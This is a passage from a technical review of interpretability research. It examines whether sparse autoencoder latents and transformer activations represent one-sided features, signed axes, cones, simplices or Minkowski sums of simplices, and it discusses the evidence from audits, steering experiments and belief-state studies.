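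The judges also saw several kinds of control items. Thirty combined sides from two different latents, 30 came from AbsTopK latents, and 30 paired latents that had nearly opposite directions in a nonnegative Gated SAE. In 12 more, both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, so a good judge should find them related. Ten items had known answers.

| Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
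| Sign-Aware Gated latents | 64% |
| Sides from two different latents | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs of Gated latents | 63% |

The judges classed the two sides as opposites in only two (1.5%) of the 135 Sign-Aware latents on which they reached a consensus, and in none of the random combinations. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their latents would beat the random controls, but the data didn't support it. One of the exceptions, in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, separates plural nouns for concrete, countable things from abstract ones.

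The judges were imperfect. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they found the passages related in only 75% of the items taken from a single side. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of 36% of the latents. Even if both latents with opposite meanings on their two sides came from that group, they would make up only about 4% of it.

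The audit rules out the idea that most two-sided latents in these SAEs are opposites that a judge can name, but they could still be opposites modestly more often than chance. Although none of the 30 random combinations were opposites, the true rate for such combinations could still be close to 10%. Human judges, larger models or SAEs with a different sparsity might also give different results.

### How unrelated features come to share an axis

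Wieciech and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective, which has no term for meaning and favours pairing features that rarely occur together, whether or not people would call them opposites.

In a sparse code, that condition excludes few pairs of features. Suppose two features are each active on 0.1% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on one token in a million. If they never occur together, their correlation is about −0.001, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and in a large share of them the two features could share a latent and rarely be active on the same token.

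As the previous section described, two mutually exclusive features lose less by sharing a line when their directions are closer to opposite. If 16,384 directions were random in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, the most opposed pair would have a cosine of about −0.13, and sharing a line would still lose more than 40% of the pair's squared length. Two features can therefore share a line with little loss only if the network already stores them in nearly opposite directions. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored features that never occurred together in this way, even though those features had no meaning.

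How well two features can share a single latent also depends on how exclusive they are. Wieciech and colleagues used synthetic data with opposite pairs of features in a plane, and varied each pair from mutually exclusive to independent. The fraction of pairs that a single latent tracked correctly fell gradually as the features became less exclusive.

### What reverses when the sign reverses

Judges can miss an opposition that matters to the network, so Wieciech and colleagues also tested what the latents do. They replaced one latent's coefficient a with a chosen value a*:

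x′ = x + (a* − a)d

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They evaluated 146 of the 150 audited latents, each in 12 held-out passages where it was active. For each passage, they tried seven values of a*, spread over the range of the latent's own negative and positive coefficients, and measured how the log-probability of every possible next token changed.

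The score is −1 times the correlation between the changes caused by the edit to the most positive value and those caused by the edit to the most negative value. It equals 1 if the two edits have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect.

| Edit | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-Aware Gated latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
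| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, edits of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite pairs of Gated latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The average over all the Sign-Aware latents was 0.83, and their effects mostly changed steadily as the coefficient rose, so raising and lowering a single signed latent's coefficient generally has opposite effects. For random directions, both edits mostly disturbed the model in similar ways.

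A simple approximation clarifies what the score measures. Suppose moving the activation by δ along d changes the log-probabilities by δg + δ²h, where g and h are lists with one entry per token. Moving it by −δ then changes them by −δg + δ²h. The first term reverses and the second doesn't. If g and h are uncorrelated across tokens, the score is

(G − H) / (G + H)

where G is the variance across tokens of the reversing part and H is the variance of the shared part. A score of 0.83 means that G is about 11 times H, while a score of −0.4 means that it is less than half of H.

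The score therefore measures how linear a direction's effect is, and a one-sided feature can also score highly. Raising an elephant feature might make "trunk" more likely, and lowering it might make "trunk" less likely. The effect would reverse perfectly, but a weaker elephant feature doesn't represent the opposite of an elephant. Two unrelated features in opposite directions can also score highly, because the network may respond to each end in its own way. This could explain why the same latents reversed reliably in the interventions but almost never looked like opposites in the audit.

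The low scores for Gated pairs are harder to interpret. If the directions in a pair are exactly opposite, raising one latent moves the activation one way along a line, and raising the other moves it the opposite way. The network receives only the edited activation, so making the same edits with one signed latent along that line would have the same effects. Nonnegativity alone therefore can't explain the difference. The pairs may not have been close enough to opposite, their directions may have had weak linear effects, or the sizes of the edits may have differed. Wieciech and colleagues matched the latents by cosine but don't report the cosines. Their experiment shows that these particular pairs don't behave as axes, but it doesn't establish this for nonnegative pairs in general.

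### Telling an axis from a shared line

A stronger test would combine Zhu and colleagues' matched sentences with Wieciech and colleagues' interventions, and add neutral cases. A latent whose positive side responds to "hot" might represent a one-sided feature, a temperature axis, or "hot" and an unrelated feature that share a line.

| Test | One-sided feature | Unrelated features on one line | Bipolar feature |
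|---|---|---|---|
| Change "hot" to "cold" in a fixed sentence | positive to zero | positive to zero | positive to negative |
| Go from "hot" through "lukewarm" to "cold" | falls to zero and stays there | falls to zero and stays there | passes through zero |
| Push the coefficient below zero | no meaningful opposite | words for the unrelated feature become likelier | words for cold become likelier |

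The middle row requires a measured coefficient of zero to correspond to a neutral state, so the offset matters. A large shared component could make the coefficient positive for both "hot" and "cold", or negative for both, even if temperature is an axis.

The gate in a Sign-Aware SAE can hide the graded part of such an axis. Wieciech and colleagues found that the typical dead zone is 7 to 12 standard deviations wide, measured on the gate's values. When a latent becomes active, its coefficient typically jumps to between 19% and 66% of its usual size. "Warm" and "cool" could therefore both get a coefficient of zero even if the activation varies smoothly between them. Measuring t, the projection of the activation onto the latent's direction before the gate, would avoid this problem.

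For the last row, a researcher needs to know which words become more likely. A correlation over the whole vocabulary doesn't show this, because it can be high even if the negative edit only suppresses the words that the positive edit promotes.

### Opposite concepts in ordinary sparse autoencoders

The same question arises for nonnegative SAEs, where opposite concepts would need two latents. An informal test from 2025 examined this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It used the published labels of latents at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B to select 20 pairs of concepts with opposite meanings. The average cosine between the directions in a pair was close to that for random pairs. The method could detect alignment, since the encoder and decoder directions of the same latent had an average cosine of about 0.7 to 0.75.

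The reverse search gave a similar result. The two most opposed latent directions at layer 10 had a cosine of −0.99, but one latent's label concerned the word "Great" in titles and the other's conversions between units of measurement. The labels of another pair, with a cosine of −0.96, concerned sports injuries and celestial bodies. This agrees with the blinded audit, in which the judges classed most of the nearly opposite pairs of Gated latents as unrelated.

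The labels are a weak point of the informal test. They are short descriptions of the text on which a latent is active, and may be uninformative for a latent that is active on much of the text. Sun and colleagues found that antipodal pairs in another set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were concentrated among these frequently active latents. Some of the strange pairs could therefore be split axes with poor labels.

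The result for concepts with opposite meanings has another explanation, which is that opposites usually share a topic. Let t be a direction for temperature in general and g a perpendicular direction that separates hot from cold. A nonnegative SAE could learn one latent with direction t + g for "hot" and another with direction t − g for "cold". Their cosine is

(‖t‖² − ‖g‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖g‖²)

The cosine is zero if t and g are equally long, and 0.6 if g is half as long as t. In both cases the network has an exact axis from cold to hot, and subtracting one latent's direction from the other's recovers that axis. A cosine near zero is therefore evidence against opposite latents, but not against a signed axis in the activations.

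### Steering below zero

Subtracting a latent's direction is a natural way to look for its opposite. The informal test used this method at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with one latent for happiness and one for sadness. The model answered "How are you?" 20 times under each form of steering, and GPT-4o compared the mood of these answers with that of unsteered answers.

Adding the happy direction made seven answers happier, and adding the sad direction made eight sadder. Subtraction did much less. Subtracting the happy direction made two answers sadder and three happier, and left 15 unchanged. Subtracting the sad direction made three happier and left 14 unchanged. We would expect this from two one-sided features that start out inactive, since removing happiness from a neutral answer doesn't make it sad.

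Adding "sad" while subtracting "happy" made 12 of 20 answers sadder, up from eight with a single edit. The reverse combination made 11 happier, up from seven. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The combined edit is also larger than either single edit, so even a real increase in effect wouldn't show that the two directions form one axis.

Researchers also use negative coefficients when they aren't looking for an opposite. For example, the SAEBench unlearning task that Zhu and colleagues used sets selected latents to negative values whenever they are active, in order to remove hazardous biology knowledge while preserving other abilities. Setting the latents to zero would remove only their own contributions, while negative values may also offset related information that other latents carry. This can work even though the suppressed knowledge has no opposite.

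## Do activations in real networks look like cones, simplices or sums of simplices?

A nonnegative SAE can only assign nonnegative coefficients, so its output can't show that the network's own features are one-sided. The network's architecture gives more direct evidence, because some of its operations can only produce nonnegative numbers.

### What the architecture guarantees

A transformer alternates attention blocks with MLP blocks. An MLP block first computes the activations of its hidden neurons. It then uses them to weight a fixed list of directions, one per neuron:

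output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a constant

An MLP block's output has the same form as x = b + Da, with the neurons' activations as coefficients. If the neurons use ReLU, the vector of activations has no negative entries, so it lies in the nonnegative orthant, which is a pointed cone. Apart from the constant, the block's output lies in the cone generated by the neurons' output directions v, but that cone may be the whole space. MLP blocks often have four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, and by Wendel's theorem, nonnegative combinations of that many random directions almost certainly fill the space when its dimension is large.

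Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU allow neurons to have slightly negative activations. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The result falls to about −0.17 near u = −0.75 and returns towards zero for lower inputs. SiLU falls to about −0.28. Adding 0.17 to every GELU activation and adjusting the constant term to compensate would make all the coefficients nonnegative, but a neuron whose GELU output was zero would then have a coefficient of 0.17.

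Neuron activations aren't guaranteed to be nonnegative in models with gating, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. These models compute two numbers for each neuron, pass the first through a smooth function and multiply the result by the second. If the function is SiLU and the numbers are 2 and −3, the activation is about −5.3. Each neuron's direction can therefore have a large positive or negative coefficient.

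An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can read from. Softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. But the head computes the value vectors from the current input, so each input has its own hull.

None of these limits applies to the residual stream, which is the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. If activations there form a cone or a simplex, the shape must come from what the network learned.

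### A cone fitted to MLP neurons

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* tests a conic description of hidden neuron activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. These activations can be negative in all three models. The method, semi-NMF, requires nonnegative coefficients but allows feature directions to have negative entries. The researchers fitted 100 to 400 features and kept only the largest entries of each direction, so each feature is a small group of neurons.

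Their first test measures whether a feature responds to a concept a person could name. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text where the feature had its highest coefficients, then wrote five sentences that express the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's average similarity to the first group to its average similarity to the second. More than 75% of features scored above zero. Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features and the same training data.

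To test causal effects, the researchers added each feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions and sampled eight continuations for each, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human scores on 50 examples. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which uses labelled examples.

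These results show that the directions are useful, but they provide little evidence about the signs of the coefficients. For each feature, the researchers tried adding both f and −f and kept the better result, so a feature would have scored just as well if its negative direction expressed the concept. The SAEs in the comparison also had nonnegative coefficients. The researchers left out principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis, which have signed coefficients, because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs at steering.

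Reconstruction error could be more informative. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons per layer, so 100 feature directions would normally be linearly independent. The cone they generate is then pointed and contains only a small part of the subspace they span. If semi-NMF reconstructed activations almost as well as the best signed fit with 100 directions, most activations would lie near such a cone.

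Even that result would be weak evidence if the activations shared a large mean. They would then form a narrow bundle around the mean direction, and 100 directions spread around the bundle could enclose whatever part of it lies in a 100-dimensional subspace. A good nonnegative fit is therefore consistent with one-sided features but doesn't show that they exist. Finding that many coefficients are exactly zero on most tokens would be stronger evidence, since they should be if the features are detectors and the offset is right.

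In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week share some neurons, and amplifying these raised the model's scores for every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases. The days therefore compete once we set aside their common part, like the mutually exclusive features that formed a centred simplex after we subtracted the mean. This doesn't mean that any single day has an opposite.

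### Beliefs as points in a simplex

The clearest evidence for simplices comes from small transformers trained on artificial data from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one, so each possible belief about the state is a point in a simplex with one corner per state.

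*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, then emit 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know the current step starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. If the first token is 0, the "emit 1" step can't have produced it, and the "emit 0" step was twice as likely to produce it as the random step. The next step is therefore "emit 1" with probability 2/3 and "emit 0" with probability 1/3. If the next token is 1, the observer knows that the random step follows, which puts the belief at a corner of the triangle of possible probabilities for the three steps.

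Their main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The beliefs an observer can have about the current state, given the tokens so far, form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token, then used linear regression to fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from its activations to the correct beliefs. The predicted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal.

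Several controls make it unlikely that the regression created this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

In another process, each third digit depends on the two random digits before it, and different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, recovering this geometry required combining the activations of all layers.

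These experiments show how the activations are arranged, but they don't determine the signs of any coefficients. Subtracting 1/3 from every belief coordinate in the Mess3 regression would make the coordinates range from −1/3 to 2/3, but it would change only the constant in the affine map, not the quality of the fit. The coordinates are nonnegative in the published analysis because the regression's targets are probabilities.

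The corners of the triangle also come from the targets. In Mess3, any state can follow any other, whatever the token, so an observer is never certain of the state and no belief reaches a corner. A vertex method that used only the activations would have to infer the corners from how the beliefs spread inside the triangle. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention in such models as moving information within the belief simplex.

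Beliefs don't always form a simplex. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on sequences that no hidden Markov process with finitely many states can generate. The most compact description of one such sequence, the Bloch Walk, uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and its beliefs lie in a two-dimensional slice of a ball. An affine map could recover this geometry from the activations of both trained transformers and trained recurrent networks. The researchers compared these fits with a classical approximation that remembers three tokens and with untrained networks, which had high errors.

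A disc has infinitely many extreme points, so it can't be written exactly as the convex hull of finitely many points. Two signed coordinates measured from its centre can describe every point in it, but any rotation of the two axes works equally well, so the signs on an axis need not correspond to opposite concepts.

### Simplices among Gemma's latents

We have no list of the hidden states behind text, so anyone looking for belief simplices in a language model has to find both the right subspace and the corners. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 latents.

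Levinson first grouped latents whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, running the clustering once with 512 groups and once with 768. For each token that activated at least one latent in a group, he computed that group's total contribution to the reconstruction. He then fitted AANet, a neural version of archetypal analysis, to these contributions. Its encoder converts each contribution into nonnegative weights that sum to one, with one weight per corner, and its decoder rebuilds the contribution from those weights. He tried two to seven corners to see how many were useful. He left out groups with only two corners because two corners form a line segment, which is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

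As a check, he applied the method to a small transformer trained on five independent processes with known beliefs. It found a separate group for each process, but the groups predicted the beliefs with an R² of only 0.31 to 0.89.

The search found 13 candidate groups in Gemma, 11 with three corners and two with four. It found three candidates among randomly assembled groups with the same distribution of sizes. That difference is hard to interpret, because the clustering step selects latents that share a subspace and random assignment doesn't. The search would probably find more candidates among the clustered groups even if none contained a simplex.

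Some candidates may also be tiling artifacts, Levinson's term for several latents that cover different parts of a triangle-shaped region without the network using any mixture of its corners. To test for this, he predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens from the corner weights, then from each latent in the group separately. If the network uses the mixture, the weights should predict better than the best single latent. He ran this test separately on activations near the corners and on those in the interior. The five candidates below passed at least one of the two tests, and no random group passed either test.

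| Group | Latents | Suggested meaning | Tokens on which the weights did better, near corners | In the interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | content, function or specialised words | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | complexity of the sentence | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504 | 22 | role in the sentence | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | grammatical person and complexity | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | grammatical person | 98% | 16% |

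Five candidate groups passed and no random groups did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only three random groups. If we spread five passes at random over all 16 groups, the three random groups would get none about 29% of the time. Two of the random groups also contained 47 and 51 latents, far more than any candidate group.

The test also gives the simplex an advantage. Levinson compared three weights that sum to one, which contain two independent numbers, with a single latent. Two signed coordinates, such as the first two principal components of the group's contributions, might have done just as well. Without that comparison, the test can show that more than one number is useful, but not that those numbers are simplex weights.

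Levinson also tried to steer the model from one corner towards another. He considered only groups in which another language model could recognise text typical of at least two corners. The eight candidates that qualified had steering scores between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Group 768_596 had the highest score, and Levinson highlights it as the only group supported by both prediction and steering. But the other four groups that passed the prediction test didn't qualify for steering, so no other group could have been supported by both.

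The three corners of that group seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. The judging model recognised second-person text at the second-person corner only 7% of the time, and most of the effective steering was between the other two corners. The evidence therefore mostly supports a segment from third-person to first-person text, which a single signed feature could describe.

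### Adding shapes together

A token can have several properties at once, each with its own set of alternatives. The Minkowski sum of two shapes contains every point you can get by adding a point from one to a point from the other. Suppose one segment runs from rabbit at (1, 0) to fox at (3, 0), and another runs from white at (0, 1) to brown at (0, 2). Their sum is a rectangle, and each corner represents an animal and a color together: a white rabbit at (1, 1), a white fox at (3, 1), a brown rabbit at (1, 2) and a brown fox at (3, 2).

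The same rectangle fits three descriptions of the coefficients. Each point in it is the sum of two weighted averages, each with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Each point is also an offset of (1, 1) plus two one-sided features, one for how fox-like the animal is and one for how brown it is. It can also be written as an offset of (2, 1.5), the middle of the rectangle, plus two signed features with coefficients between −1 and 1. So evidence that activations form a sum of segments can't show whether the features are one-sided or signed.

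In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks form such sums when the data have independent parts. They ran three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes in parallel and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token. The five outputs can't be identified from a token's number alone.

Beliefs about one process vary in two dimensions, so a transformer could track the five beliefs separately and add them using ten dimensions. Tracking every joint combination of hidden states would take up to 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in activations, whereas tracking the joint combinations would need 135 to explain the same share. Limited space wasn't the only reason, because networks with a 480-dimensional residual stream gave similar results.

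The researchers then varied one process at a time to find the subspace that represents it. The dimensions needed for the five processes added up to 14, while all the activations together needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped little. The learned token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, had about 12 substantial dimensions, which matches a sum of simplices. Each of the three processes with three possible outputs contributes a triangle (2 dimensions), and each of the two with four contributes a tetrahedron (3 dimensions), for a total of 12. Later activations represent beliefs rather than outputs. They are sums of triangular and disc-shaped regions, so they aren't purely sums of simplices.

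The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones so that tracking each process separately would be inaccurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so beliefs about different processes become correlated. Early in training, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions. When the noise was strong, they later used more dimensions to predict better. This suggests that transformers tend to represent the processes as a sum of separate parts. However, the number of dimensions and the right angles between subspaces would be the same if the coordinates within each part were signed.

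### From attention heads to a sum of hulls

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the activations of DINOv2-B, a vision model, also form a Minkowski sum. Under its Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, each token's activation is the sum of a few mixtures, perhaps one for the kind of animal, one for position and one for depth. Each mixture is a weighted average of extreme examples, called archetypes.

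They derive the geometry from attention. Head h averages the tokens' value vectors vₕᵢ with weights αₕᵢ, and a matrix Wₕ maps the average into the residual stream. Adding the heads gives

y = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ Wₕvₕᵢ

A linear map sends the convex hull of the value vectors to the convex hull of the mapped vectors. Each head therefore contributes a point in the convex hull of its mapped value vectors, and the sum of these contributions, y, lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls.

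Attention outputs fill the whole sum of simplices if every head can produce any set of weights. Fel and colleagues prove this under the condition that a head's scores, before softmax, can take any values up to a shared additive constant. DINOv2-B fails this condition because it processes 261 tokens per image but computes each head's scores from 64-dimensional queries, so the scores can vary in at most 64 dimensions. For this model, the derivation guarantees only that attention outputs lie inside the sum.

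That guarantee applies to each image separately, but the hypothesis is stronger because it requires a whole layer to share one set of archetypes. The activations also include the token's earlier residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks, whose nonlinear step may not preserve weighted averages.

Fel and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence from the last layer. They say it is compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. One experiment compares two paths from one token's activation to another's. The straight line quickly leaves the region where they find real activations, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. They interpret the second path as a series of small changes in the mixture weights.

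But a Minkowski sum of convex hulls is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If activations filled a single sum, the straight line should have stayed near real activations. The result fits better if each input uses a different selection of hulls, which the hypothesis allows, or if activations occupy only part of the sum. The path through neighbours isn't informative, because it moves between real activations and would stay near the data whatever their shape.

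With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructs the tokens as well as an SAE that has 32,000 latents and uses about eight per token, despite having stricter constraints. However, archetypal analysis chooses new archetypes for each image, while the SAE's latents have to work for all images.

PCA with nine components would be a suitable signed comparison for ten archetypes. Ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and PCA finds the best such space for each image, so its error can never be higher. Fel and colleagues show separately that a few principal components explain most of the variation within an image. The low error of archetypal analysis may therefore mainly reflect this low dimension. If its error were close to that of nine-component PCA, that would suggest the tokens stay inside a hull with few corners.

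The remaining evidence is that, after clustering, the table of which archetypes contribute to the same tokens shows distinct blocks. The hypothesis predicts this if each block of archetypes belongs to one hull. But an image of a rabbit on grass could produce the same blocks if rabbit patches mix some archetypes and grass patches mix others. Fel and colleagues found no such clear groups in the joint activity of the SAE's latents when they compared it with random and shuffled data.

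Fel and colleagues show that different sets of shapes can have the same Minkowski sum, so even knowing the sum exactly isn't enough to identify its parts. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three segments and also the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. From the hexagon alone, we can't tell whether it represents three axes or two properties with three alternatives each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the parts.

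The SAE provides some evidence for signed axes. A small number of its 32,000 latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the pairs that Fel and colleagues show have opposite meanings, including white and black shirts and vertical and horizontal lines. They don't report a blinded test, so these examples don't show how common such axes are. In language models, the blinded audit in the previous section found that pairs with nearly opposite directions seldom had opposite meanings.

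DINOv2's activations can't all lie in a narrow cone with its apex at the origin, even though the SAE's coefficients are nonnegative. This SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, and some pairs of its directions are nearly opposite, which is possible only if the activations themselves spread over almost 180 degrees.

### When the method supplies the shape

The studies above mostly compare one nonnegative method with another, or with random data. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain why such comparisons can't establish the geometry of the activations. They describe an SAE's encoder as a linear step followed by a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. The choice of set determines which shapes the SAE can detect.

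Suppose the linear step gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.8). The table shows the nearest allowed code under four constraints. The last is AbsTopK's absolute-value rule, which Hindupur and colleagues don't include.

| Allowed codes | Nearest code | Shape it implies |
|---|---|---|
| nonnegative (ReLU) | (0.9, 0.5, 0) | cone |
| nonnegative, at most one nonzero | (0.9, 0, 0) | separate rays |
| nonnegative, sum equal to one | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | simplex |
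| either sign, at most two nonzero | (0.9, 0, −0.8) | planes |

An analyst who sees only one row could mistake its shape for a property of the network. The negative value disappears in the first three rows, regardless of what it represented.

The constraint also determines which inputs can activate a latent. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the others. Hindupur and colleagues built two-dimensional data in which one concept met this condition and another didn't. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no latent that picked out the second concept well. Their own design, SpaDE, did well on both. It measures the activation's distances to learned points and projects the result onto a simplex, so each latent can respond to a bounded region.

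TopK instead had high error for concepts that varied in more than k dimensions. In DINOv2 and in a small language model trained on formal languages, SpaDE's latents also matched individual concepts more closely than the other SAEs' latents did.

This success supports SpaDE's assumptions as a whole, but not its nonnegativity in particular. SpaDE and ReLU SAEs both exclude negative coefficients, and they differ in that SpaDE uses distances and requires the coefficients to sum to one. Testing whether the sign constraint contributes anything would require a signed version of SpaDE.

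A network can also be designed to have this geometry. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) adds a step after selected layers to replace each activation with a nearby weighted average of a few learned archetypes, ideally the nearest. The next layer receives only this average, so the mixture weights exactly describe its input. The paper reports little loss of performance, which shows that networks can work with activations confined to such a shape. But the design forces the mixture weights to be nonnegative, so they aren't evidence that an ordinary network would learn one-sided features.
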